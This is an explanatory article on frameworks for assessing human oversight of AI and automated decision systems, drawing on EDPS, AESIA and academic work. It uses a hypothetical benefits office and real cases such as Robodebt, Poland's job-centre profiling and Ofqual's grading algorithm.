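# Frameworks for assessing human oversight of AI systems in organisations

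## What human oversight is and what it means to assess it

Human oversight of an automated system is the work of people who watch the system and step in when its outputs or behaviour put someone at risk. Laws and company policies often require it where a system affects people's benefits, jobs, health or liberty. An assessment framework is a structured set of questions, criteria or tests for judging whether an organisation's people can do that work and whether they do it.

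In a hypothetical benefits office, a system recommends each day whether to grant or refuse 1,000 claims, and it gets 50 wrong. A caseworker must review each recommendation, may overrule it, and signs the decision. The signatures don't show that the caseworkers really oversee the system, since a caseworker can sign without reading. The number of overrulings is only slightly more informative. Ten overrulings a day could correct ten of the 50 errors, leaving 40 wrong decisions, or they could reverse ten correct recommendations, leaving 60 wrong decisions, ten more than if the office had left the system alone.

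### The definition and its parts

The working definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Organisations often divide this work among several people. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

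The word "deliberate" excludes mistakes caught by chance. A caseworker who happens to notice a mistaken refusal does something useful, but the office has oversight only if it has given her that task, trained her for it and defined her position in the organisation.

"Distributed" means that the caseworker is seldom the only overseer. She may check individual claims while a specialist handles borderline ones, developers study the system's behaviour over months, and a compliance officer monitors what they pass to one another. Each needs an explicit share of the responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues listed the roles involved in overseeing a hiring system, they found two designated overseers, each of whom might leave the checking to the other.

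Monitoring means comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. A caseworker who has nothing to compare the system's recommendation with is not monitoring in this sense. Intervening means acting on what monitoring reveals, by correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case, or having the system retrained or redesigned. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and the power to take it.

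"Effective" is the hardest word in the definition, because Gaube and colleagues allow three increasingly demanding senses of it:

- Handover: people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for instance when a claimant's income records contradict each other.
- Error detection: people find wrong outputs among those that look normal, and decide whether to override them.
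- Synergy: people and system together do better than either would alone. If caseworkers without the system would make 80 mistakes in 1,000 claims, and the system without caseworkers makes 50, the two together must make fewer than 50.

An office can meet the handover standard and still miss all 50 of its errors, so an assessor who calls its oversight effective has to say which standard they used.

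Other bodies define oversight differently. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, focuses on real-time oversight because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. The scope statement of a draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), equates oversight with human control and monitoring of AI systems. That wording leaves out the aim of reducing risk, so it gives an assessor nothing to measure success against.

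### Disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping

"Overruling" covers several different acts. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lists them for systems it classes as high-risk. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard from the German standards body DIN, sets separate functional requirements for each act. The draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, so its wording may still change.

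A caseworker disregards an output when she ignores it and decides the claim from the file, though she may reach the same result. She overrides it when she replaces it with her own decision, for example by granting a claim that the system would have refused. She reverses it when the office has already cut someone's payment on the system's recommendation and she restores the payment. Stopping halts the whole system, so the office loses the 950 correct recommendations along with the 50 wrong ones. Under Article 14, a stopped system should come to rest in a safe state. For the office, that would sensibly mean that claims pass to caseworkers instead of waiting unpaid.

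These differences matter to an assessor because the acts leave different evidence and require different authority. A log of overrides will not show that a caseworker disregarded the system's recommendation if they reached the same decision independently. An office may also let any caseworker override a single recommendation but give nobody on duty the authority to stop the system.

### In, on and over the loop

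Much of the literature describes the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the model.

In governance, a person in the loop must act before a decision can take effect. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the example of an AI system that extracts data from benefit applications, checks the data against other records and drafts a decision. An employee then decides and signs. A person on the loop watches a system act by itself and can intervene, as when an analyst releases a payment that a bank's system has blocked.

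The meaning of "over the loop" is less settled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for people who set a system's objectives and review its aggregate performance, a role that datos.gob.es calls "human in command". The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. An assessor who finds the phrase in a company's policy should therefore ask what the company means by it.

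*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes being in the loop from being on the loop by the person's causal role rather than their position. A person is in the loop, as a gate, if no decision is made until they act. They are on the loop, as a switch, if the decision goes ahead even when they do nothing. The caseworkers are gates. If the office changed its rules so that every recommendation took effect at five o'clock unless a caseworker objected, they would become switches, even though they sat at the same screens. A caseworker who fell behind would then let errors through, whereas under the current rules she would only delay claims.

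Baum and Laux go further and argue that only the switch role is oversight in the proper sense. On their view, a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer. This departs from common usage (the PDPC describes the human in the loop as the most active form of oversight), but even someone who rejects their definition can accept that a compulsory signature is not evidence of judgement. Caseworkers hold both roles, because a claim cannot move until they act and the office also expects them to judge the system as if from outside. Baum and Laux see no contradiction in this, but they warn that a person who runs a process can lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. They suggest that someone independent at another level of the organisation review the pattern of decisions, or that the system's designers make it show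 where the caseworker and an independent benchmark disagree.

### Automated decisions, responsible bodies and automation bias

In automated decision-making (ADM), a system makes decisions about people or things with little or no human involvement. The system need not use AI, as the EDPS also counts programs that follow fixed rules. A decision-support system, like the one in the invented office, recommends a decision that a person formally makes. When staff routinely accept its recommendations, there is little practical difference between the two, and the scholar Ben Wagner has called the result "quasi-automation". The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it decided alone.

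EU law divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. The benefits office is a deployer, and its software supplier is a provider. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the provider of a high-risk system determines the oversight measures, either building them in or leaving them for the deployer to carry out, and that the deployer assigns people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the supplier never built a way to reverse a decision, the office cannot make up for that by training its staff.

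Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough, affects experts too. The EDPS describes an experiment published in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

### Four questions for an assessor

An assessor can ask whether the office has documented its oversight, whether its caseworkers are able to oversee the system, whether they actually do so, and whether their oversight reduces harm. Some frameworks already assess documentation and ability separately. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) has one check for whether an organisation has defined and documented its oversight mechanisms and another for whether operators are able to supervise the system and intervene.

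Each question about oversight needs different evidence. Policies and training records show what an organisation has documented. To learn whether caseworkers are able to oversee a system, an assessor has to look at their time, information and authority, and try the controls. Only records of their behaviour, or a test, will show what they do. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ends of a range of methods. At one end, an auditor works through a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training and whether there is a stop button. At the other, researchers have overseers monitor a system for a set time and record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. Checklists are inexpensive but can credit an organisation with oversight that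 does not work. Tests need specialists and money, and their results may not carry over to another setting. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for example by running a test wherever the checklist gives no clear result, but that rule would miss cases where the checklist result is clear but wrong.

An assessor who asks only for documents would pass the invented office, for example. Its policy names the caseworkers as overseers, each of them has a training certificate, and every screen has a button for overruling the recommendation. But the caseworkers are hardly able to oversee anything, because they see the recommendation without the income records behind it and need a supervisor's written consent to overrule it. They also don't exercise oversight in practice. They approve all 1,000 recommendations after a glance, so all 50 wrong decisions reach claimants, just as they would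 without human review.

Poland's job centres came close to this. From 2014 a scoring system used 24 data points to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could refuse the result. According to early statistics that Jedrzej Niklas reports in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they accepted just over 99 in 100 results, mostly because they lacked time but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors. Their rare refusals did not mean they were satisfied with the system. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, though a centre could say this without thinking each result wrong. The government moved to abolish the scoring by the end of 2019, after a defeat in the Constitutional Court.

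Staff may also be able to oversee a system but not do so in practice. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a system matched tax records against the incomes that welfare claimants had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. The EDPS holds that staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system, but that many passed notices without proper review because management put volume before accuracy. Arguably, such targets take away the ability to override. Either way, an assessor who had checked only permissions and training would have missed the problem.

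Conduct, in turn, does not show whether oversight prevents harm. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS reasonably takes this as a reason to doubt how independent the officers' judgement was, but the rate alone cannot confirm that doubt. In the invented office, caseworkers who caught all 50 errors and left everything else alone would also follow the system in 95% of cases. An auditor has to know which recommendations people rejected and whether they were right to reject them.

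An accurate count of errors does not measure harm, because some errors do more damage than others. A wrongful refusal may leave a family unable to pay its rent, while a wrongful award costs the office money. Some harm also cannot be seen in any single case. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the scoring rules assessed women differently from men and were more likely to place single mothers, disabled people and rural residents in the group that received the least help. A clerk who carefully checked each case against those rules would have found no errors.

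### Kinds of assessment

Who carries out an assessment, and for what purpose, is a separate matter from which of the four questions it answers. An outside auditor who reads only policies learns less about the office than a manager who sits beside a caseworker for a day. The usual kinds are these:

- Self-assessment: the organisation's own staff judge its practice, for example with the guide that, as Computer Weekly reported, Singapore's media and technology regulator developed to accompany the country's AI governance framework.
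- Internal audit: auditors inside the organisation, but independent of the team that runs the system, examine the oversight.
- External audit: auditors from outside do so; the EDPS wants them to come regularly and to examine the people as well as the technology.
- Certification: an outside body attests that an organisation, product or process meets a published standard.
- Impact assessment: an organisation works out how a system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups or society, a task for which ISO's *AI system impact assessment* (2025) gives guidance.

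## The conditions an overseer needs to succeed

If the caseworkers in the benefits office miss every error, an assessor still has to find out why. Missing records, missing authority and missing interest call for different remedies. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an overseer must meet, and both the EDPS and Gaube and colleagues have since built on them. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and ask when a person can reliably achieve it. Their answer is that the person needs:

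- Causal power: the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier.
- Epistemic access: enough knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
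- Self-control: the ability to choose any course of action that is open and to follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions: the aim of reducing risks, while giving suitable weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users.

### Why each condition is necessary

Each condition's importance is easiest to see when it is missing and the other three are met. A caseworker without causal power can recognise all 50 wrong recommendations, but all 50 will still reach claimants. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or objecting in a workplace that ignores objections by default. Overriding a recommendation, for which the office always requires written consent, is a real but unattractive option if supervisors sometimes consent and a pseudo-option if they never do, so an assessor has to find out how they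 decided past requests.

A caseworker without epistemic access can override recommendations but cannot tell which ones to override. If the staff overrode 100 of the day's 1,000 recommendations at random, they would on average correct five errors and create 95 new ones, raising the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 140.

An overseer's self-control includes her ability to pay attention as well as her freedom to act. A person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find the work so dull that her mind wanders, even if she has the knowledge and controls she needs. Lack of sleep can have the same effect. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) adds the case of an overseer who is threatened into doing what someone else wants.

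Finally, an overseer needs fitting intentions, because power, knowledge and self-control make her effective at whatever she wants to do. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could use all three to override the high rankings of applicants of colour.

An overseer with poor motives arguably still meets the condition if she aims to prevent errors. For example, a caseworker who cares nothing for claimants might catch every error because she fears a disciplinary hearing. A caseworker who does not aim to prevent errors may still prevent a harm by luck, but the office cannot rely on that.

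### Whether the four conditions suffice

Sterz and colleagues define an overseer as effective "if and only if" she meets all four conditions. Yet a conscientious, well-informed caseworker with full authority can still misread a payslip. One could reply that the definitions require "sufficient" knowledge, and that a caseworker who misread the payslip lacked knowledge she needed in that case. But this makes the conditions sufficient partly by definition, because after any failure someone can say that power or knowledge fell short. Nobody can test the claim unless the organisation decides in advance how much of each is enough.

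Sterz and colleagues intentionally leave that threshold vague because different settings need different levels of power and knowledge. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The conditions therefore help an assessor identify why oversight might fail more than they help confirm that it works. Oversight will probably fail if one condition is missing, but even when all four seem to be present, the assessor still does not know how many of the 50 errors the caseworkers catch.

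Competence is not on the list because, in their view, it improves oversight by helping the overseer meet the other conditions. For example, a caseworker can learn in training what a typical error looks like, or how to notice when she has stopped paying attention.

Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, an office that gives its caseworkers neither records nor authority cannot fairly blame them for the errors they sign, although Sterz and colleagues caution against using the account as a legal test. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment about a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.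 The experiment measured perceptions, so it does not show that these participants actually knew less. Staff who lack authority may likewise report that they lack knowledge, whether or not they do, which gives an assessor a reason not to rely on a staff survey alone.

### The preconditions for monitoring and intervention

"Epistemic access" is too broad a category to use in an inspection. Gaube and colleagues break it down by treating monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers look for cues that something is wrong and gather evidence until it justifies intervening. They name three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention.

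| Precondition | What it requires | How it could fail in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Relevant cues reach the overseer in time | The income records are in another system, which caseworkers cannot open |
| Information detection | The overseer notices the cues | The records are on the screen, but a mismatch appears in small type among 40 other fields |
| Information interpretation | The overseer draws the right conclusion from the cues | A caseworker sees two different incomes and assumes a typing error, but the claimant does seasonal work |
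| Oversight capability | The overseer has the authority, skill, willingness, grasp of the situation and coordination with colleagues to act | A caseworker assumes that the specialist for borderline claims will deal with the problem |
| Intervention feasibility | A suitable action exists, at an acceptable effort, cost and risk | A supervisor's consent to an override takes 20 minutes to obtain |

Each failure needs its own remedy. Giving caseworkers access to the records does not make small type on the screen easier to read, and a clearer screen does not help someone who mistakes seasonal work for a typing error. Whether overrides are feasible also depends on how many are needed. One 20-minute override a day is manageable, but 50 would take almost 17 hours of staff time.

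The breakdown makes fitting intentions harder to see. Gaube and colleagues include willingness, meaning tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility, as one part of oversight capability, and they list poor motivation among the factors that impair detection. Their template for documenting oversight also covers overseers' goals and priorities. But an assessor who worked only from the five preconditions could record a caseworker's indifference as a failure to notice cues and recommend improving the screen display.

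### Handover, error detection and synergy

How much power and knowledge an overseer needs depends on which of the three forms of effectiveness the organisation is aiming for.

For a handover, the overseer needs a warning, an up-to-date picture of the situation and time to take control. Handover also depends on the system. The EDPS points out that systems often cannot judge the limits of their own competence, and that even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if its developers gave it no way to defer to a person. Suppose the benefits system sets aside 20 further claims a day because the income records conflict, and caseworkers decide all 20 correctly. The office would pass a test of handover even though the 50 wrong recommendations, none of which the system had set aside, went through.

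Error detection requires more knowledge, because nothing marks the wrong recommendations as unusual. The overseer needs information independent of the recommendation and has to decide when to trust the recommendation. Suppose caseworkers catch 30 of the system's 50 daily errors but also override 40 correct recommendations. An assessor who counts only the errors caught would report a success rate of 60%. Yet the office would make 60 wrong decisions a day, 20 that the caseworkers missed and 40 that they created, whereas the system alone would make 50.

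If the caseworkers wrongly overrode only ten recommendations, the office would make 30 wrong decisions. That is fewer than the 50 the system would make alone or the 80 the caseworkers would make unaided, so the office would achieve synergy. This standard is difficult to meet. Sterz and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that results were mixed and that some critics saw no evidence that people and systems together reliably decide better than either does alone.

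A test of synergy can also show whether the office should use the system at all. Suppose the system alone would make 50 mistakes, better-trained caseworkers alone would make 40, and those caseworkers using the system would make 45. Their oversight makes the system safer, but claimants would be better off if the office switched it off. A test of handover or error detection would not reveal this.

### Three real failures

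A lack of causal power seems to explain only part of why clerks in Poland's job centres accepted almost every result of the scoring system. The EDPS describes the clerks as functionally unable to intervene, and reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Where managers prohibited them, the override function was a pseudo-option. But *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites early ministry data showing that 49.3% of clerks nationally had changed at least one classification, so about half had been able to override a result.

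The condition clerks mainly lacked was epistemic access, because they didn't have time to learn enough about the person they were interviewing. The average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question, and that year there were 234 unemployed people for every clerk.

The software's design also made intervention less feasible. A clerk who changed a classification had to type a justification, which the ministry could check, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. Sterz and colleagues write more generally that overseers who must file a report after each override may leave an output alone if they doubt they can explain changing it.

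The clerks also had more causal power than the override figures show, because they decided how to put the questions and how to fit the answers into a fixed list, which had no entry for homelessness or a criminal record. They sometimes used this power to cut people off from support. One reported strategy was to make sure that homeless people ended up in the group that got the least help, whatever their automated score. Job centres with better results received extra money for staff bonuses, which gave them a reason to favour people who were likely to find work anyway. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, also found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how the clerks oversaw it.

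The EDPS blames management's volume targets for the poor review of debt notices in Australia's Robodebt scheme, and gives fitting intentions as the missing condition. The findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme do not support this for the scheme's online phase. According to a passage of the Commission's report in AIhub's *the flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023), there was no meaningful human intervention in that phase when the scheme calculated debts and notified people of them. Notices of debts based on incorrect data went out without review. Before the online system, a compliance officer took part in every investigation, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017).

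In the online phase, causal power was missing because there was no overseer between the calculation and the person who received the debt notice. The EDPS's diagnosis may fit staff who handled notices at other stages. Whoever decided to remove the officers may also have had the wrong priorities, but that would be a fault in management, not in the overseers.

Putting the officers back might not have been enough. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months, then spent six months on benefits with no income, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even while on benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of this method was inaccurate and unlawful. An officer who checked the arithmetic of a single notice would have found nothing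 wrong. To prevent the harm, she would have needed to know that the method was faulty and to have the power to stop its use in every case.

In England in 2020, experts examined an automated system but could not change it. When the pandemic prevented school exams, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, though this is not an error rate, since teachers may predict too generously. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. The advisers therefore lacked causal power, and the conditions placed on the statisticians restricted their epistemic access.

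### When the employer rewards speed

Suppose the benefits office corrects its earlier faults. It gives each of 20 caseworkers 50 claims a day, access to the income records and the authority to override recommendations without asking anyone. A proper check takes eight minutes, so 50 claims take six hours and 40 minutes, which fits into a working day. But the office also pays a bonus for every extra claim a caseworker closes, so one caseworker approves each recommendation after a glance and takes on as many extra claims as she can.

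An overseer lacks fitting intentions if she has causal power and can open the relevant records with one click, but chooses not to. An assessor who watched her work might instead report a lack of epistemic access, because she does not know whether the recommendation is right when she makes the decision, but better information would not help her.

She may still sincerely want to protect claimants. Sterz and colleagues ask only for a "pro tanto" intention to reduce risks, which other considerations can outweigh if the overseer weighs them suitably. Speed can be a proper consideration, because late payment also harms claimants, but a personal bonus is much harder to defend as a reason to leave a file unread.

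Removing the bonus might not solve the problem. The EDPS describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests before fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. A caseworker may therefore favour speed simply because she believes her managers do.

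An assessor can examine incentives directly but can only infer intentions. Asking caseworkers about their motives reveals little, because they all know which answer is expected. Their conduct is also ambiguous, since quick approvals may come from indifference, exhaustion, automation bias or well-founded trust in the system. Sterz and colleagues are unsure whether the carelessness that people learn when a system works well for a long time is a problem of self-control or of intentions. They also find that fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the AI Act, which is concerned with what people do.

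An assessor can find better evidence about incentives than about character. The assessor can read the pay rules and targets, compare the effort of approving with that of overriding, and ask what happened to the last caseworker whose override proved wrong. The office could also suspend the bonus for half of its teams for a month and change nothing else. If those teams opened more files and caught more errors than the others, the office would know, without judging anyone's character, that the bonus had been weakening oversight.

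This approach would not identify overseers whose bad aims have nothing to do with pay, such as the racist in the admissions office. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions, but acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with ill intentions. To find these overseers, an assessor has to look for patterns in the overrides. If one caseworker refuses foreign-born claimants against the system's advice far more often than her colleagues do in similar cases, the office has reason to investigate. It should not assume malice, since misreading foreign documents could produce the same pattern.

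## How the assessment frameworks are built

Regulators, researchers and private authors have published checklists, templates and catalogues of controls that an assessor can use to examine an office's authority, information and incentives. These materials differ in whether they cover a single system or a whole organisation, and in what an organisation must show to claim it has met an item.

### Documents, capacities and results

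Most items in these instruments call for one of three things:

- Document: the organisation has a policy, procedure, definition or record. The benefits office meets such an item by producing the file.
- Capacity: people have something they need, such as training, time, authority or a usable screen. The office has to show that its caseworkers really have it.
- Result: the organisation gathers evidence of what its overseers did or achieved, such as the share of errors they caught.

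The wording of an item can change what evidence it requires. For example, the training item that Langer and colleagues derive from Article 14 asks for training that enables overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations. A certificate proves only that the training took place, so an assessor would need a test to prove that overseers understand the system. Langer and colleagues also doubt that anyone can write a complete checklist, because it is always possible to make a requirement more specific, for instance by adding a maximum length for an oversight shift. They warn that without testable standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

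### A checklist of working conditions

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* is a self-assessment form for the EU's own institutions. It builds on a paper in which the EDPS (2025) defined oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator. The checklist defines oversight more broadly, as a set of measures to minimise harm to individuals during and after a system's operation, so the definition also covers appeals and the investigation of failures.

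The form has 41 items under 15 themes but only 39 tick boxes, so two items appear to lack their own box. Section 1 applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect individuals. Section 2 applies where operators supervise a system and have the authority to intervene. The EDPS did not sort the items by kind; the counts below group them by what would satisfy each item's wording.

| Theme | What the items cover | Document | Capacity | Result |
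|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 1** | | **10** | **10** | **4** |
| Governance | Roles, responsibilities and escalation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User training | The system's limits, past failures, ethics, automation bias | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Accountability | Root-cause analysis, decision logs, lessons learned, review after updates | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Engagement | Performance indicators, their review, training for top management | 1 | 1 | 2 |
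| Explainability | Plain-language reasons, traceable decisions, confidence scores | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Four eyes | A second independent check, disputes, agreement rates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feedback loops | Appeals, use of feedback to improve the system | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise | A list of the skills each role needs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Critical awareness | Tests of staff without the system, rotation between tasks | 0 | 1 | 1 |
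| **Section 2** | | **3** | **6** | **8** |
| Authorisation | Defined tasks, permission to override, power to stop the system | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Time for review | Workload limits, no competing tasks, breaks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Interface design | Usability tests, reaction times, override buttons, masked data | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Auditing | Analysis of overrides, internal and external audits | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Vigilance aids | Planted anomalies, speed and accuracy of responses | 0 | 0 | 2 |
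| Sampling | Regular checks on a mixed sample of decision logs | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **13** | **16** | **12** |

Some items could go in another column. The EDPS wants performance indicators for oversight, such as an error detection rate, but this counts as a document because an office satisfies the item by defining the indicator. A "formalised requirement" for cool-down periods in stressful work also counts as a document, since an office can have the rule without giving anyone a break. Usability testing counts as a capacity because it concerns whether operators can use the screen. An independent audit counts as a result, although an auditor could look only at paperwork. A reader who classified all four differently would count 12 documents, 16 capacities and 13 results.

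Two thirds of the result items are in Section 2, which covers whether operators have the authority to intervene but applies only where they have it. An office that gave its caseworkers no authority could skip the section, including its questions about audits, planted errors and workload. A sensible assessor would apply the section wherever an organisation has told staff to supervise a system.

None of the 12 result items sets a pass mark. An office satisfies the item "The average reaction time from operators is measured" even if the average is two seconds. If the caseworkers in the benefits office still approve everything after a glance, their managers could record an agreement rate of 100% and a score of zero on planted errors, and tick both boxes. The completed form would not show these alarming results, so an assessor should ask to see the measurements as well as the ticks.

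The sampling items leave a similar gap. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sample rate. At that rate, reviewers would examine 100 of the office's 1,000 daily decisions, including on average five of the 50 wrong ones. They might find all five by checking the claimants' income records, but will find none if they only confirm that each log entry is complete.

Some features on the list can also harm oversight. The EDPS wants systems to display confidence scores, but Gaube and colleagues, who documented the oversight of a medical system, listed poorly calibrated confidence scores among the ways supporting technology can fail. The EDPS also wants interfaces to mask sensitive data unless it is strictly necessary for the review. If the office masked a claimant's health records, a caseworker might not see why the claimant's income had dropped.

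The EDPS presents the checklist as a tool to measure the maturity of oversight measures, though it defines no maturity levels. It also states that the checklist is not a formal compliance test. In the introduction it warns that an organisation should not put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. The EDPS doesn't define "frequent", so the office would have to judge whether the 50 corrections the benefits system needs in every 1,000 claims count as frequent.

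The EDPS reports no trial of the checklist, so it is unknown whether two assessors would tick the same boxes for the same office, or whether organisations with more ticks catch more errors.

### A template for describing who oversees what

Gaube and colleagues offer a template in which an organisation describes its oversight in prose. It has three parts:

- Task: the work itself, the AI system, the people who use it or whom it affects, and the organisation around them.
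- Oversight: the overseers' task, any technology that supports them, the overseers themselves, and the organisation in which they work.
- Process: how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene.

The organisation completes the oversight and process parts separately for people who watch individual outputs, people who study the system's behaviour over time, and people who enforce rules. A full form therefore has 28 entries, four on the task and 24 on oversight. Each entry comes with prompts, which for overseers include competence, authority, responsibility and intentions. Gaube and colleagues tell users to first choose which layers of oversight are relevant and which they are responsible for, and to treat the prompts as examples they can change or leave out.

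In the benefits office as it first stood, the overseer received the recommendation without the income records, and every override needed a supervisor's consent. The first fact would have gone in the monitoring entry, which covers the signals that reach the overseer, and the second in the entry on decisions. A manager who had never sat beside a caseworker might not have known either. Gaube and colleagues found that detailed answers need input from people who work directly with the system as well as from technical, governance and ethics specialists.

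They tried the template on four cases, and a team of co-authors with expertise in the field filled it in for each one. In the hiring case, a system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores.

The completed form helps to explain why two overseers in this case might each have relied on the other. It gives oversight roles to a hiring manager, a technician and a compliance officer. The technician and the compliance officer may each stop the scoring at their own discretion, but the form sets no threshold at which either must do so. The hiring manager both uses and oversees the system, and is also responsible for completing the hiring quickly. The team left out the prompts on the overseers' authority and on the measurable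 outcomes of oversight. The instructions allow such omissions, so an organisation can skip its weakest points.

The other cases show how broadly "overseer" can be interpreted. In the air traffic control case, controllers oversee the system's predictions as part of their ordinary work. The team identified unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors as a risk. It also discussed measures, which the template does not require, with safety incidents as the main measure and late arrivals as a secondary one.

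In automated insulin delivery, the main overseer is the patient, who may be asleep while the device adjusts the dose. A parent or school nurse sometimes takes over. The insulin team described no compliance oversight, although it noted on its form that medical device authorities regulate these systems heavily. The diagnostics team, which dealt with software that flags bleeding in head scans, completed all three layers. Radiologists correct individual outputs, senior staff look for clusters of overrides, and regulators and compliance officers can restrict the system's use.

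Gaube and colleagues kept the differences between the forms to show that the template is flexible. The trial shows that experts can use the template in very different settings and that it can expose an unclear division of roles. But the experts had helped to write the paper, and none of the four forms includes how many errors the overseers catch. No one has yet tested whether an ordinary organisation would find its own gaps this way, or correct them afterwards.

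### A guide that follows the law

Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, AESIA (2025), starts from the legal text. Its guide to human oversight goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, quotes each requirement, explains it and names measures that would help to meet it. The measures are:

- Design and development: the provider builds a system that people can understand and whose risks they can manage. The deployer specifies what it needs and checks the system in acceptance tests.
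- Interface: the provider supplies a screen through which both technical and non-technical staff can monitor the system.
- Governance model: provider and deployer each set up a mixed team, procedures, risk management and training. An evaluation checks whether people have absorbed the training.
- Forced errors: the provider builds a test mode that produces wrong outputs on purpose. The deployer uses it before release and in training, but not in live service.
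- Level of autonomy: the deployer decides whether a person approves each action or reviews actions afterwards. The provider builds the necessary controls, including a way to switch the system off immediately.

One of the guide's two invented examples, a system that proposes aid for families, closely resembles the benefits office. AESIA recommends that a public official validate each proposed amount. In a forced-error test, the system proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount. In normal use, the system records its proposal and the official's final decision. An assessor could calculate the override rate from that record.

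An organisation cannot use the guide on its own. AESIA refers readers to its guide on transparency for the requirements that overseers understand the system and interpret its output correctly, and to its guide on risk management for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The guide ends with a list of 32 documents. The provider produces 20 of them, the deployer produces 11, and they share one on biometric identification. Eight of the deployer's 11 set out what the system must support under other articles of the AI Act. Only the other three describe the deployer's own oversight: its governance model, the level of autonomy it has chosen and the procedure that goes with that level.

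The only document on the list for forced errors is the provider's manual for the test mode. AESIA advises deployers to analyse how staff respond to the errors but lists no document for recording the findings. The benefits office could therefore assemble a complete file without running the test.

AESIA (2025) explains the self-assessment questionnaire that accompanies the guides in a separate manual. Each of 12 requirements, including human oversight, has its own spreadsheet with nine tabs. The organisation reads guiding questions about each measure. For every paragraph of the law that the measure serves, it then records how difficult the measure would be to apply and how far it has documented and implemented the measure. The spreadsheet uses the second answer to produce a work plan outline. Organisations can also propose their own measures for a public body to approve.

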